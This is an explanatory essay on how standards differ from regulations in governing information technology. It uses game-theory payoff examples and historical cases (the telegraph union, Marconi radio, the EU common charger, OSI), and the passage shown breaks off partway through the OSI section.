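# Standard-setting and regulation as two ways of governing information technology and advanced AI

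## What separates a standard from a regulation?

A standard is a documented specification or procedure for common use, and firms are free to ignore it unless a law or a contract requires it. A regulation is a binding rule on what private parties may do, made by a public authority and backed by penalties. The two are easy to confuse because they often deal with the same products, sometimes in the same words.

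The PDF file format is a standard. A company that makes word-processing software can leave it out without being fined. But its customers want to send documents that anyone can open, so the company adds PDF export, which becomes a little more useful with every other program that reads the format. Adopting the standard takes some engineering time and little else. By contrast, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, forbids an app maker from selling its users' location histories to advertisers unless it has a lawful ground such as the users' consent. Authorities can fine serious offenders up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Without such a ground, the app maker has to give up a source of income, and the people who benefit are mostly not the ones who pay it.

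### The legal line

The usual definition of a standard comes from *Guide 2*, a vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish together. The entry *standard* (2013) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, reproduces it. Under this definition, a standard is a document established by consensus and approved by a recognised body. It provides "rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results", for common and repeated use, and aims at "the optimum degree of order in a given context". This covers both a specification for a screw thread and a procedure for auditing a company. The definition does not specify whether anyone has to comply.

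Guide 2 uses a separate term, "regulation", for binding rules. *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a list of the Guide 2 vocabulary from Croatia's standards institute, HZN, defines a regulation as a document of binding legislative rules that an authority adopts. A technical regulation is one that provides technical requirements, and it can do so by referring to a standard, so it may contain very little technical detail of its own.

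Trade law distinguishes the two more sharply. Under the World Trade Organization's treaty on product rules, the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, compliance with a technical regulation is mandatory and compliance with a standard is voluntary. The departure from Guide 2 is deliberate, since the treaty's explanatory note states that standards under Guide 2 may be mandatory or voluntary, then defines them as voluntary for the treaty's purposes. The note also extends the treaty to documents that are not based on consensus.

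The treaty also links standards to regulations. As the political scientists Büthe and Mattli explain in *Standards for global markets*, it obliges member states to use international standards whenever possible as the technical basis for laws that affect market access. But Roberts and Ziosi note in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that the duty has a broad exception for cases where an international standard would be ineffective or inappropriate, and that national rules diverge in practice.

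People often confuse standards with regulations, according to *Technical Barriers to Trade* (2022), a handbook chapter from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Official titles add to the confusion. The US "federal standard" for child car seats, for example, is law. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) reports that it runs to more than 18,000 words and even specifies the temperature at which a laboratory must machine-wash the test dummies' clothes (71 to 82 °C). Lawyers also use "standard" for a deliberately vague rule, such as a duty to take reasonable care, but that is not the meaning used here.

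### Matching others, or giving something up

How compliance affects a firm depends on the problem a rule addresses, and cannot be inferred from whether the rule is voluntary. Roberts and Ziosi use a classification of standards from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal. Some standards let technologies connect, as a common rail gauge does, and some let organisations deal with each other more easily, as a standard contract does. Others address externalities, which are harms or benefits to people who had no say in the action that caused them, as with pollution. Abbott and Snidal also count as externalities the effects that one country's laws have on firms in another.

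A compatibility standard lets products or organisations work together, so each adopter gains as others adopt it. A protective standard places a burden on its adopters mainly to spare other people harm. Standards that reconcile different countries' laws fit less neatly into either category. Under a common safety framework, firms may have to take burdensome precautions but avoid having to meet several national versions of the same requirement. Roberts and Ziosi observe that many international AI standards are meant to do both.

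Lives can depend on compatibility. Büthe and Mattli recount that when fire destroyed much of historic Baltimore in the early 1900s, crews came from as far away as New York but largely stood idle because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. Yet no fire department would have had to give up anything it valued to use a common coupling.

Crossing the legal distinction with the functional one gives four cells, and information technology has examples of each.

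| | Helps parties match each other | Makes parties give something up |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | ISO/IEC 19941, on interoperability between cloud services | ISO/IEC 27001, on managing information security |
| Binding | The EU's common charger directive, which requires USB-C sockets | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts the use of personal data |

People who contrast "standards" with "regulation" are usually thinking of two of these cells, the voluntary file format and the binding ban, but the confusion comes from the other two.

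The EU's common charger is a compatibility standard that became compulsory. Manufacturers first tried voluntary agreements, but Croatia Week (2026) reports that these achieved little, and the European Commission proposed a law in September 2021. The resulting directive dates from November 2022 (European Parliament, *Radio Equipment Directive*, 2022). It has covered phones, tablets, headphones and other small devices since 28 December 2024 and laptops since 28 April 2026. The European Commission's *EU common charger rules* (2024) estimates that consumers would save roughly €250 million a year by not buying chargers they don't need.

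Engineers had written the USB-C specification years before those dates, and many firms already used the plug. The law took away the choice to use something else. Makers of powerful gaming laptops and workstations, for example, had often kept to their own round or square plugs, according to blue News' *All laptops must now use the same charging connector* (2026). Even with a shared socket, not every cable suits every device, because an ordinary phone cable may carry only 15 to 27 watts, while a modern laptop usually needs 65 to 100 or more.

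ISO/IEC 27001 is the reverse case, a protective standard that the law generally leaves voluntary. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages information security. Roberts and Ziosi place it among the standards that deal with externalities. The fit is imperfect because a firm that secures its systems also protects itself. But when a company loses its customers' records, much of the damage falls on the customers, so a company counting only its own losses would spend too little on prevention.

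A limit is any rule that requires private parties to give up something profitable, whether it is a law, a treaty or a standard. The data protection rule in the table is plainly a limit. The charger directive is mostly not, though it was for some firms. Büthe and Mattli describe phone makers that changed battery shapes and connectors with every model so that customers had to buy replacements from the same brand. For a firm that earns money this way, a compulsory common plug is a limit as well as a convenience. The table records only the directive's main effect.

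Stated purposes can also mislead. In 1986 a Japanese consumer-safety association adopted a standard for skis that was presented as a safety measure but protected the country's young ski industry, which had requested it. Skis had to meet certain design specifications to earn a safety seal, and no foreign manufacturer's skis did. Büthe and Mattli report that the official reason was that Japanese snow was "different".

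### Who writes them

Regulations come from legislatures and from agencies that legislatures have empowered to make rules. Standards have more varied origins. An agency with sole authority over a subject may write a specification and impose it, or require it in public purchasing. Sometimes agencies in several countries write rival specifications, and one prevails because it governs the market that manufacturers most want to enter. Private firms compete in the same way. Büthe and Mattli cite Microsoft Windows and the Blu-ray disc as specifications that became standards because the market settled on them. Such a *de facto* standard can govern an industry without meeting the Guide 2 definition, since no recognised body has to approve it.

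Industry consortia, groups of companies that draft a specification together, fall between the single dominant firm and the formal standards body. One example is the USB Implementers Forum, which maintains USB-C.

In most industries, though, standards are set mainly through voluntary cooperation inside a standards body. ISO and IEC together account for about 80 percent of international product standards, by Büthe and Mattli's count. Other important bodies for information technology are the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which is a United Nations agency, the engineers' association IEEE, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's protocols. *Small Yards, Big Tents* (Kerry, 2024) explains that ISO and IEC work through one national body per country, which may be part of the government or independent of it, while IEEE has its own members.

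Governments differ in how closely they are involved in standard-setting. In the United States, Kerry writes, industry leads and the government mainly convenes the process and takes part as one participant among others. The European Commission can ask European standards bodies for standards that support its laws, but these make up only about a fifth of standards in the EU. In China, a state agency directs the system and ministries lead in their own sectors, but companies do most of the drafting.

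Companies do most of the standard-setting elsewhere as well. Standards bodies are open in principle to consumer groups, trade unions and academics, yet Büthe and Mattli find non-commercial interests under-represented. The Ada Lovelace Institute says some of the reasons are membership fees, opaque procedures, and finished standards that can cost hundreds of pounds to read. This matters more for protective standards than for compatibility standards, because the firms that must connect their products help write compatibility standards, while the people a protective standard would spare from harm mostly have no part in writing it.

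### How a text wins approval

In standard-setting, consensus has a technical meaning. Electropedia's entry *consensus* (2013) defines it as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important group concerned. The process must also try to take every party's views into account, but the agreement need not be unanimous.

The ISO/IEC joint directives (2026) set out the procedure. Once experts have a working text, the committee circulates a draft to its members, who have eight weeks by default to comment. The committee must respond to every comment. The chair then judges whether consensus exists. An objector who persists has a right to a hearing and can appeal, but has no veto. The committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but they may go ahead if they fail.

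All national bodies then have 12 weeks to vote formally on what ISO and IEC call the enquiry draft. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members, the national bodies that have signed up to work actively on the subject, are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count.

Suppose 30 participating members vote 21 to 9 in favour of a draft, and 10 other countries vote 8 to 2 in favour. The draft has enough support among participating members, at 70 percent, but it fails because 11 of the 40 total votes, or 27.5 percent, are negative.

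A draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. If the committee makes technical changes, the revised text normally goes to a final six-week vote under the same two tests. A text that goes through every round spends at least 26 weeks out for comment or ballot, on top of the time it takes to write.

Patents have separate rules because a standard that requires one company's invention would let that company charge everyone who follows it. Everyone who helps draft a standard must tell the committee about any relevant patent they know of. Whoever proposed the standard then asks the patent's holder to declare that it is willing to negotiate licences worldwide on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If the holder doesn't, the standard can't include the patented item unless the organisation's governing council allows it.

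A vote at ISO or IEC settles the text of an international standard but doesn't oblige anyone to use it. Members have the right to republish the text as a national standard, and a country that voted against it can choose not to adopt it. By contrast, a company must comply with a law that applies to it, even if it opposed the law before parliament passed it.

### What makes firms comply

A regulation is backed by an authority that can inspect and punish. In Ireland, for instance, the communications regulator ComReg is the market surveillance authority for the charger rule, so it polices the products on sale. ComReg also enforces the EU's Electromagnetic Compatibility Directive. That law is largely protective, despite its name, because it limits how much a device may interfere with other people's equipment.

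ISO and IEC have no inspectors to enforce their standards. Compatibility standards rarely need them because incompatible products are hard to sell, and Roberts and Ziosi find that firms adopt such standards with little prompting. Protective standards usually need outside pressure, such as a large customer that refuses to buy from uncertified suppliers or a government that writes the standard into its purchasing terms. Courts can also add pressure. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that a court may use a standard to judge whether a company behaved reasonably, so compliance gives the company some protection from liability.

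Legislators and agencies can also write a standard into law, with weaker or stronger effect. The EU mostly takes a weaker approach. Following a "harmonised standard" is optional, but a firm that does so is presumed to have met the matching legal duty. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplaces, often refers directly to standards from the ANSI system in its rules. When it makes one of them a requirement, employers must follow a standard that used to be voluntary, even though its text hasn't changed.

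## Why is agreement on standards easier to reach than agreement on limits?

Firms and governments can argue for years over a standard, such as which plug to use, but once most of them have adopted one, hardly anyone gains by switching to another. With a limit, the parties may readily agree that all of them should hold back, but each then has a reason to exceed it while the others comply. Political scientists and economists explain this difference with game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

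### Two distinctions, four kinds of problem

Roberts and Ziosi borrow their classification of standards from Abbott and Snidal's *International "Standards" and International Governance* (2000). It rests on two distinctions, one of which is between ordinary externalities and network externalities. Pollution is an ordinary, or "Pigovian", externality (after the economist Arthur Pigou). A factory saves money by dumping waste in a river, and the waste harms the towns downstream.

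According to Gandal (2002), in *Compatibility, Standardization, and Network Effects*, a network effect exists when consumers benefit more from a product as more people buy compatible ones. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, explain that the effect can be direct or indirect. A new telephone subscriber directly benefits everyone who might want to call them. A new owner of a games console benefits other owners indirectly, because a larger audience attracts more games.

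Network externalities and ordinary externalities give people different incentives. Someone who joins a network helps the other users and benefits from their participation in return, whereas a factory that installs a filter helps the towns downstream but gets little or nothing back. Abbott and Snidal therefore treat network externalities as coordination problems, in which each party wants to do what the others do and the difficulty is settling on one option. They treat ordinary externalities as prisoner's dilemmas, in which everyone gains if all hold back, but each party does better by not holding back, whatever the others do.

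Büthe and Mattli also distinguish externalities by their source. Some are physical or technological, like waste in a river or a hose that doesn't fit a hydrant. Others come from government policy. For example, American and European road-safety agencies require different crash-test dummies, although both sides took part in agreeing on a common side-impact dummy in 2004. Büthe and Mattli report that carmakers therefore have to go through at least two sets of tests. This is a network externality between laws, because each agency's rule would be more useful if the other agency had the same one.

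Policy can also produce a prisoner's dilemma. A government can help its own industry with a product rule that foreign firms can't meet. Japan's ski makers hoped their safety seal would work this way. If every government does this, exporters everywhere lose, but a government that drops its rule while the others keep theirs loses most.

According to Abbott and Snidal, these four situations typically lead to different mixtures of private and public governance, depending on what each side wants and is competent to do. Whether governance is national, regional or global depends on how far the problem reaches and what the institutions at each level can handle. The last column of the table applies this reasoning to each situation.

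| Problem | Example | Governance this points to |
|---|---|---|
| Technological, network | Hose couplings, charging plugs | Private standards bodies, covering the area in which the products are sold |
| Technological, ordinary | Pollution | A public authority covering the area of the harm, or a treaty where no such authority exists |
| Policy, network | Two crash-test regimes for one car | Governments that match or recognise each other's rules, with industry supplying technical detail |
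| Policy, ordinary | Product rules that shut out foreign firms | Governments that bind one another by treaty and have some way to respond to breaches |

Engineers at competing firms need little help from the state to design a coupling, because they know how and their employers want one. They may also know how to filter waste, but their employers would rather not pay for it. Policy problems need governments because only governments can change their own laws. In the third row, though, governments have reasons of their own to cooperate. In *Standardization Policy and International Trade*, Gandal and Shy (2000) modelled how governments decide whether to recognise foreign standards, given network effects and the cost of converting between standards. Governments that had to recognise all foreign standards or none always recognised them all. The crash-test dummy case suggests that real agencies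 are slower to do so.

### Coordination and collaboration

The contrast between these two kinds of problem is older than Abbott and Snidal's paper. In *Coordination and collaboration* (1982), the political scientist Arthur Stein asked why self-interested states, with no government above them, would ever agree to decide things jointly, and he gave two reasons. In a "dilemma of common interests", states that act separately end up with a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together. To escape it they must collaborate, which means watching for cheating and making sure that everyone complies. In a "dilemma of common aversions", states all want to avoid the same bad result but may disagree about which alternative to choose, and a convention is enough to solve the problem.

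*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) lists Stein's examples of collaboration and coordination. The examples of collaboration are the American-Soviet talks on limiting nuclear weapons and the International Coffee Agreement, which divided up the world coffee market. Product standards and the conventions for radio and air traffic are examples of coordination.

Duncan Snidal showed in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) that coordination games have very different properties from the prisoner's dilemma, which scholars had come to treat as the one basic problem of cooperation.

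Stein calls coordination "self-enforcing" in a strict sense. Breaking an arrangement must immediately harm the party that breaks it, even if nobody responds. A driver who ignores a traffic light risks a crash right away, whereas a government that secretly builds more missiles than a treaty allows loses nothing until someone finds out and reacts. Other writers also use the term for arrangements that hold only because parties fear later retaliation for cheating. Stein's definition is more useful here because it separates agreements that need monitoring from those that don't.

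### Three games for two firms

Suppose two firms must each choose between technical designs A and B, and neither cares which one they use as long as their products work together. In each cell below, the first number is Firm 1's gain and the second is Firm 2's.

| | Firm 2 chooses A | Firm 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 chooses A | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Firm 1 chooses B | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both matching outcomes are self-enforcing. If the firms have settled on A, either one would drop from 3 to 0 by switching to B alone. Each only needs to learn what the other will do, and a phone call might be enough. Paper size is close to this case. Charnovitz (2002), in *International Standards and the WTO*, gives it as an example of a standard whose exact definition matters less than people sharing it. The United States uses "letter" paper and most other countries use A4, which is slightly taller and narrower.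 Büthe and Mattli note that few people knew about the mismatch until they began sending documents abroad by computer.

Usually, though, each firm has a favourite. It may have built a factory around one design or hold patents on it.

| | Firm 2 chooses A | Firm 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 chooses A | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Firm 1 chooses B | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

The firms now have a reason to disagree, but both matching outcomes are still self-enforcing. If A becomes the standard, Firm 2 gets only 2 and may resent it, but it would get nothing by choosing a different standard.

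The disagreement can still hurt both firms before it is settled. Suppose they have to choose at the same moment without talking. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each backs its own favourite two-thirds of the time. They then choose the same design only four times in nine, and each earns an average of 4/3, less than the 2 it would get by accepting the other's design. Tossing a coin to pick the standard would give each of them an average of 3. A committee could also make the choice, perhaps with more attention to which design is better, and it wouldn't need any power to punish the loser.

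Farrell and Simcoe write this game in general form. Each firm gets C from a match, an extra D if the match is on its preferred design, and B if the two firms choose different designs. (In the table above, C and D are both 2 and B is 0.) A common standard holds as long as C is greater than B. A large D makes the fight over the standard worse, but it doesn't give the loser a reason to leave afterwards. If B were 3 because each firm already had enough customers of its own, the loser would leave a match worth 2, and the two designs would coexist.

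A limit produces a third pattern. Here each firm can hold back from something profitable, such as selling its users' data, or carry on.

| | Firm 2 holds back | Firm 2 carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Firm 1 carries on | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Firm 2 holds back, Firm 1 earns 4 by carrying on and 3 by holding back. If Firm 2 carries on, Firm 1 earns 2 by carrying on and 1 by holding back. Firm 1 therefore earns 1 more by carrying on in either case, and so does Firm 2. The only self-enforcing outcome is that both carry on and earn 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each earn if both held back.

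Talking helps much less here than in the first two games. Even if both firms sincerely promise to hold back, each will still earn 1 more by breaking its promise. If a firm that carries on can expect to lose more than 1 to a penalty, holding back is the better choice whatever the other firm does.

The "good" outcome in this table is good for the two firms, but not necessarily for anyone else. Stein points out that companies trying to fix prices face the same dilemma, because each gains by undercutting the others, and that the rest of society is better off if the price-fixing fails. The fact that a limit is hard to keep therefore does not mean that people ought to keep it.

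### Ten firms and one holdout

Real standards and limits involve more than two parties, which makes the position of a single holdout easier to see. Suppose ten firms are each deciding whether to adopt a compatibility standard. Adoption costs a firm 4, and the firm gains 1 for every other firm that adopts. A firm that stays out gets 0.

Now suppose a limit also costs each complying firm 4. Each time a firm complies, all ten firms gain 1, including the one that complied. They might all draw clean water from the same lake, for example. The complying firm spends 4 and gets back 1, so it loses 3. But the ten firms together gain 10 at a cost of 4, a net gain of 6.

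| Other firms taking part | Standard: adopt | Standard: stay out | Limit: comply | Limit: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

With the standard, a firm's best choice depends on how many others have already adopted it. The first adopter loses 4. A firm breaks even if four others have adopted and gains 1 if five have. Beyond that point, each new adopter makes the standard more attractive to the rest, and economists say the market "tips". If all ten firms adopt, each gains 5.

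With the limit, refusing is worth 3 more than complying, however many others comply. So all ten refuse and get 0, when each could have had 6.

Suppose every firm is taking part and one considers leaving. Leaving would cut its payoff from 5 to 0 under the standard but raise it from 6 to 9 under the limit. In both cases, each of the other nine firms would lose 1. The standard holds because a firm that leaves also hurts itself, but the limit breaks down because a firm gains by leaving.

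To keep the holdout within the limit, the penalty for breaking it must be greater than 3. The penalty could be a fine or the loss of a contract. If inspectors catch only one offender in four, the penalty must be greater than 12. It must also be enforceable, which is a problem if the firm can move to a country without the rule.

No firm wants to be the first to adopt the standard, so a world in which nobody adopts is also self-enforcing. But the standard can get past this without the permanent enforcer that the limit needs. If six firms agree to adopt on the same day, each has five partners and gains 1. None of the six wants to back out, and the other four now gain by joining. An industry consortium or one large customer can organise this, and neither is needed once the market has tipped.

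### How standards fail

In this example, adoption costs little compared with the benefit of a full network. If it cost 10, no firm would ever adopt, because there are only nine others to connect with. Household plugs may be a case where switching costs more than it is worth. Büthe and Mattli call them strikingly unstandardised, even among countries with the same voltage, and some of the designs in use are not as safe as they could be. Switching to a common design would take hundreds of millions of adapters and, eventually, the replacement of every outlet in many countries. Engineers haven't found a plug that fits more than a few countries' sockets and is at least as safe as the current ones. A country whose design was chosen would avoid most of the cost, so countries also disagree over who should pay.

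Rival camps can delay a standard even when everyone wants one. Each side tries to be the first to get its design past the tipping point. It courts early customers and tries to convince everyone else that it will win, because that belief can be self-fulfilling. Sony put a Blu-ray player in its PlayStation games console to help Blu-ray beat HD-DVD, a rival video disc. Customers who fear choosing the losing design may wait. Farrell and Simcoe cite research finding that the advance announcement of the DIVX format temporarily slowed sales of DVD players.

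Negotiation in a standards body avoids some of this waste but can take a long time. A model by Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, summarised by Farrell and Simcoe, predicts that committees reach a common standard more often than market contests do, but take longer. Committees also seem to slow down when more money is at stake. Simcoe found that delays at the IETF grew as the internet became a commercial platform.

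Fearon's main argument is that parties bargain harder over a deal that will last, so the likely lifetime of a standard matters too. Suppose the second game's payoffs come every year and the standard will last ten years. Firm 2 can give in now and collect 2 a year, or 20 in all. Or it can hold out for a year, earn nothing, and hope that Firm 1 gives in. If Firm 1 does, Firm 2 collects 4 a year for nine years, or 36. If Firm 1 doesn't and Firm 2 gives in after that year, Firm 2 collects 18. Holding out is worthwhile if the chance of success is better than one in nine. If the standard will last only two years, holding out earns Firm 2 at most 4, the same as giving in immediately.

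Patents give firms even more to gain or lose from a standard. A firm with a patent on part of a standard can wait until its competitors have built products around the standard and then demand high royalties. Standards bodies such as ISO and IEC ask for reasonable licensing terms, but Farrell and Simcoe say that "reasonable" is hard to enforce and that these policies don't bind firms that stay out of the process. They also report that patents disclosed in formal standard-setting end up in court unusually often.

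Finally, an industry can agree on the wrong standard. Suppose ten firms all use an old standard that they have already paid for, and each gets a benefit of 1 from each of its nine partners, or 9 in total. A new standard would give each firm 2 per partner, but switching costs 4. If every firm switched, each would get 14. A firm that switched alone would lose the 9 and still pay the 4. No firm gains by switching until five others have, so the incentive that keeps a good standard in place can also keep a bad one in place.

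Economists disagree about how often people get stuck with an inferior standard. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David presented as such a case. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute the evidence and argue that markets normally find the best available technology if it is worth the cost of switching. Farrell and Simcoe think it would be hard to find a natural experiment that could settle the matter.

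Standards can be hard to agree on, but failure to agree is often tolerable because people find ways around it. Two camps fought over the protocol for 56K modems, which connected home computers to the internet by telephone line, and settled on a compromise that used parts of both designs. Most software can read several image formats, so nobody has had to choose one. Two incompatible mobile phone systems each won a large share of the world market.

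### How limits hold

Some limits hold without a higher authority to enforce them. The best-known explanation is that the parties expect to deal with each other again. During the Cold War, each superpower could leave the other's spy satellites alone because it wanted its own to survive. Fearon uses this example to show how an unspoken threat of retaliation can support cooperation.

The third game shows what such a threat requires. Suppose the two firms play it every year, and each holds back until the other carries on, after which it never holds back again. A firm that cheats gains 1 this year, by getting 4 instead of 3, and loses 1 in every later year, by getting 2 instead of 3. Let *d* be the value of a payoff next year as a fraction of the same payoff today. Holding back is at least as good as cheating if

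3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*),

which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/2. A firm that gives next year at least half the weight of this year can afford to be honest.

This result assumes that each firm sees immediately what the other has done. If cheating goes unnoticed for two years, the cheating firm collects its extra 1 twice before retaliation starts, and the required *d* rises to about 0.71. The slower the detection, the more patient the firms have to be. This is one reason arms treaties put so much effort into inspection, which a plug standard doesn't need.

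Stein doubted that repetition would do much to help states cooperate. The argument holds only if the game goes on indefinitely, but states can disappear. The stakes are also typically so high that fear of exploitation will lead states to defect first unless they have a formal agreement. Later theorists replied that states usually do deal with each other repeatedly on the same issue, and that international institutions can supply the information needed to detect cheating.

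Fearon accepts that repeated dealings make an agreement easier to enforce, but argues that they also make it harder to reach, for the same reason given above for long-lived standards. On this view, it is a mistake to sort international problems into coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas, because nearly every agreement starts with bargaining over terms and most then need enforcement. For example, negotiators on an arms treaty must decide who gives up which weapons before anyone has a chance to cheat.

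This criticism of the two-way split is fair, and it means that talks on standards may be slow. But the main difference between standards and limits is still enforcement. Fearon allows that a few agreements, such as guidelines for air traffic control, may largely enforce themselves. Most of the difficulty with a compatibility standard is over once the parties agree on it, whereas a limit must also be enforced for as long as it lasts.

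*Learning from regulatory failure* (2024) reports an experiment in which groups clearly found it easier to agree to conserve a shared pool of resources than to agree on penalties for breaking that agreement. The groups could discuss how to manage the pool, and 96 percent agreed on a conservation plan. Only about a third set up penalties for breaking it, and more than half decided against them. The groups with penalties did better, with a median score of about 398 tokens against 358 for the rest, but some of the gap may reflect the kind of people in them, since the groups chose for themselves whether to have penalties.

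Countries can also form a coalition whose members do more when another country joins and less when one leaves, so a country that leaves loses some of the benefit it was getting from the others. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* (2016) describes this idea, which comes from research on environmental treaties.

In the ten-firm example, five firms could keep to the limit this way. Each would gain 5 and spend 4, for a net gain of 1. If one left, the other four would only break even, and if they then gave up, the firm that left would lose its net gain of 1. A coalition of six would not hold. Each member would net 2, but any of them could expect to get 5 by leaving, because the remaining five would still have reason to continue. The coalition therefore stops at five firms, and the five outside it get 5 each without keeping to the limit.

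Getting everyone to join takes further pressure on outsiders. *Earth stewardship* (2022) credits part of the success of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, to its threat to restrict trade with countries that didn't join. Suppose each complying firm in the example refuses some business with firms that don't comply, so that a holdout loses 0.5 for each firm that complies. With nine others complying, a holdout saves 3 and loses 4.5. Complying becomes the better choice once seven others do it. The limit now has a tipping point, like a standard, and the prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination problem.

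Such threats have to be believable, and they can harm the countries that make them. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* (2019) notes wide agreement that punishment is very difficult to put into practice in international agreements. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* (2021), drawing on work by Jon Hovi and colleagues, says that a climate treaty must give countries reasons to join with serious commitments, to stay in, and to do what they promised. Users of a compatibility standard that has passed its tipping point have all three reasons without anyone having to arrange them.

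These remedies all assume that the parties themselves would be better off if everyone held back. In the lake example they would be, because the firms drink the water. But suppose the ten firms are upstream of the lake, and each firm's compliance is worth 10 to the people living on the shore and nothing to the firms. If all ten comply, each firm is 4 worse off. This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because the firms have no shared interest in the limit, and neither patience nor a coalition among them will produce it. Someone who represents the people on the shore has to impose the limit or pay for it. Many protective standards are closer to this case than to the prisoner's dilemma.

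### The same label on different games

By Farrell and Simcoe's count, roughly 43 percent of American National Standards are compatibility standards, and much of the rest deals with safety and with measuring performance. Both kinds are called standards and come from similar committees, but whether firms will follow them depends on what happens to a firm that doesn't.

Even safety standards differ in whether manufacturers have a commercial reason to follow them. Büthe and Mattli give the example of a standard for gas ovens, which specifies a design whose parts won't expand in the heat and cause a leak. Buyers have good reason to want an oven that meets it, so a manufacturer that ignores the standard may lose sales. Suppose the same committee wrote another standard that made ovens more expensive in order to reduce their effect on the climate. Most of the benefit would go to people other than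 the buyer, and a manufacturer that ignored the standard could undercut those that followed it. The committee might pass both standards by the same vote, but the second would be a limit and would need enforcement.

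## Does the history of networked technologies bear this out?

If the argument is right, competitors should be able to agree on how to connect their networks without an enforcer, but they should fail to hold one another to limits that hurt their own interests unless someone can punish violations. Firms and governments have fought over how to connect networks since the 1850s, and have sometimes tried to agree on restraint through the same kind of committee they used to set connection standards. Most of these cases fit the argument, but early radio fits it badly.

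### Telegraph and radio

In the 1850s, telegrams often had to stop at European borders, where a clerk wrote out the message and handed it to a colleague from the neighbouring country's service, who keyed it in again. Neighbours signed agreements to join their lines, but each agreement covered only a few countries. In May 1865, twenty European states signed a single convention in Paris and founded the International Telegraph Union, the ancestor of today's ITU. They adopted the Morse instrument for international lines and the gold franc for settling accounts, but each government kept control over content and could stop any telegram it thought dangerous to the state or contrary to public order.

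The International Telegraph Union had no real way to punish anyone and hardly needed one, because a country that insisted on its own code would have cut its merchants off from the international network. Britain joined in 1871, soon after it nationalised its private telegraph companies. The United States, where private companies still owned the lines, did not join for decades. American telegrams still reached Europe because the cable companies followed the union's procedures in practice.

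Radio is the harder case. The Marconi company dominated early radio communication with ships. It leased out its sets with operators, whom it told not to exchange ordinary messages with ships that carried a rival's equipment. In 1902, according to the usual account, a Marconi station on the American coast refused a message of thanks from Prince Henry of Prussia to President Roosevelt because the prince's ship had German sets. Germany called a conference the next year. In 1906, nearly thirty states met in Berlin and agreed that coast stations must exchange messages with ships regardless of the make of radio on board.

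Shipowners, passengers and every other manufacturer stood to gain from interconnection. But Marconi already had so many coast stations that it lost little by rejecting a common standard, and its refusal to connect gave shipowners a reason to lease from it. Britain and Italy, which had close ties to the company, resisted at first, and it took a treaty to overrule Marconi. So even a compatibility standard may have to be made compulsory when one party controls most of the network.

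### When a state can act alone

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner compared four issues in international communications. He found that states had formed regimes, meaning shared sets of principles, rules and procedures, for allocating radio spectrum and for telecommunications, but not for radio broadcasting or remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites).

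Two radio stations that use the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other, so even a powerful state needs its neighbours' cooperation. For decades, governments registered the frequencies they were using and expected latecomers to work around them. This suited countries that could afford to start early. Poorer countries feared that the best frequencies and satellite positions would be taken before they could use them, so they pressed the ITU to reserve a share for them. By 1988, ITU conferences had promised every country at least one orbital position.

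An international telephone call also needs a carrier in the other country that is willing to connect it. National monopolies, usually post offices, ran the service jointly and divided the revenue. That arrangement came under pressure in the 1980s, when the United States and Britain opened their markets to competition and pushed other countries to follow.

Broadcasting is different because a state can transmit into another country without help from the government there, although that government may try to jam the signal. The Soviet Union and many developing countries wanted broadcasters to get consent first, while Western governments defended the free flow of information. In 1982, a large majority of the UN General Assembly voted for a consent rule for satellite television. The United States, Britain and Japan were among those that voted against it, and the resolution was not binding.

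Remote sensing followed a similar course. The United States launched its first Landsat satellite in 1972 and could photograph any country without permission. The countries being photographed wanted a say in who received the images, but they had little bargaining power.

Krasner argues that the parties in these cases disagreed about which point to choose on the "Pareto frontier", the set of outcomes from which no one can gain unless someone else loses. He denies that they faced a prisoner's dilemma. In his account, national power settled the disagreement. A powerful state can decide who takes part, commit itself first so that others have to follow, or change the payoffs by linking the issue to another one. In the earlier game between two firms that prefer different designs, such a state would get 4 and the other side would get 2.

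This usefully corrects the idea that coordination is neutral technical work. It also fits the distinction between standards and limits better than it first appears to. States formed regimes where they needed one another to communicate at all, and the terms changed as power shifted. Where a strong state could already do what it wanted, it declined other states' requests to accept a limit.

Power is hard to test as an explanation, though, because it is easy to identify the stronger party after seeing who won. Dependence is easier to check in advance. An engineer in the 1920s could have predicted that two transmitters would interfere with each other and that a broadcast could cross a border without permission.

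### The internet protocols against OSI

In the 1970s, most computers could easily exchange data only with others from the same manufacturer. In 1977, ISO set up a committee to write Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a full set of standards for connecting any computer to any other. European governments, national telephone monopolies and computer makers that wanted to loosen IBM's hold on its customers supported OSI. In 1984 ISO published OSI's reference model, which divides communication into seven layers, from the cable up to the application.

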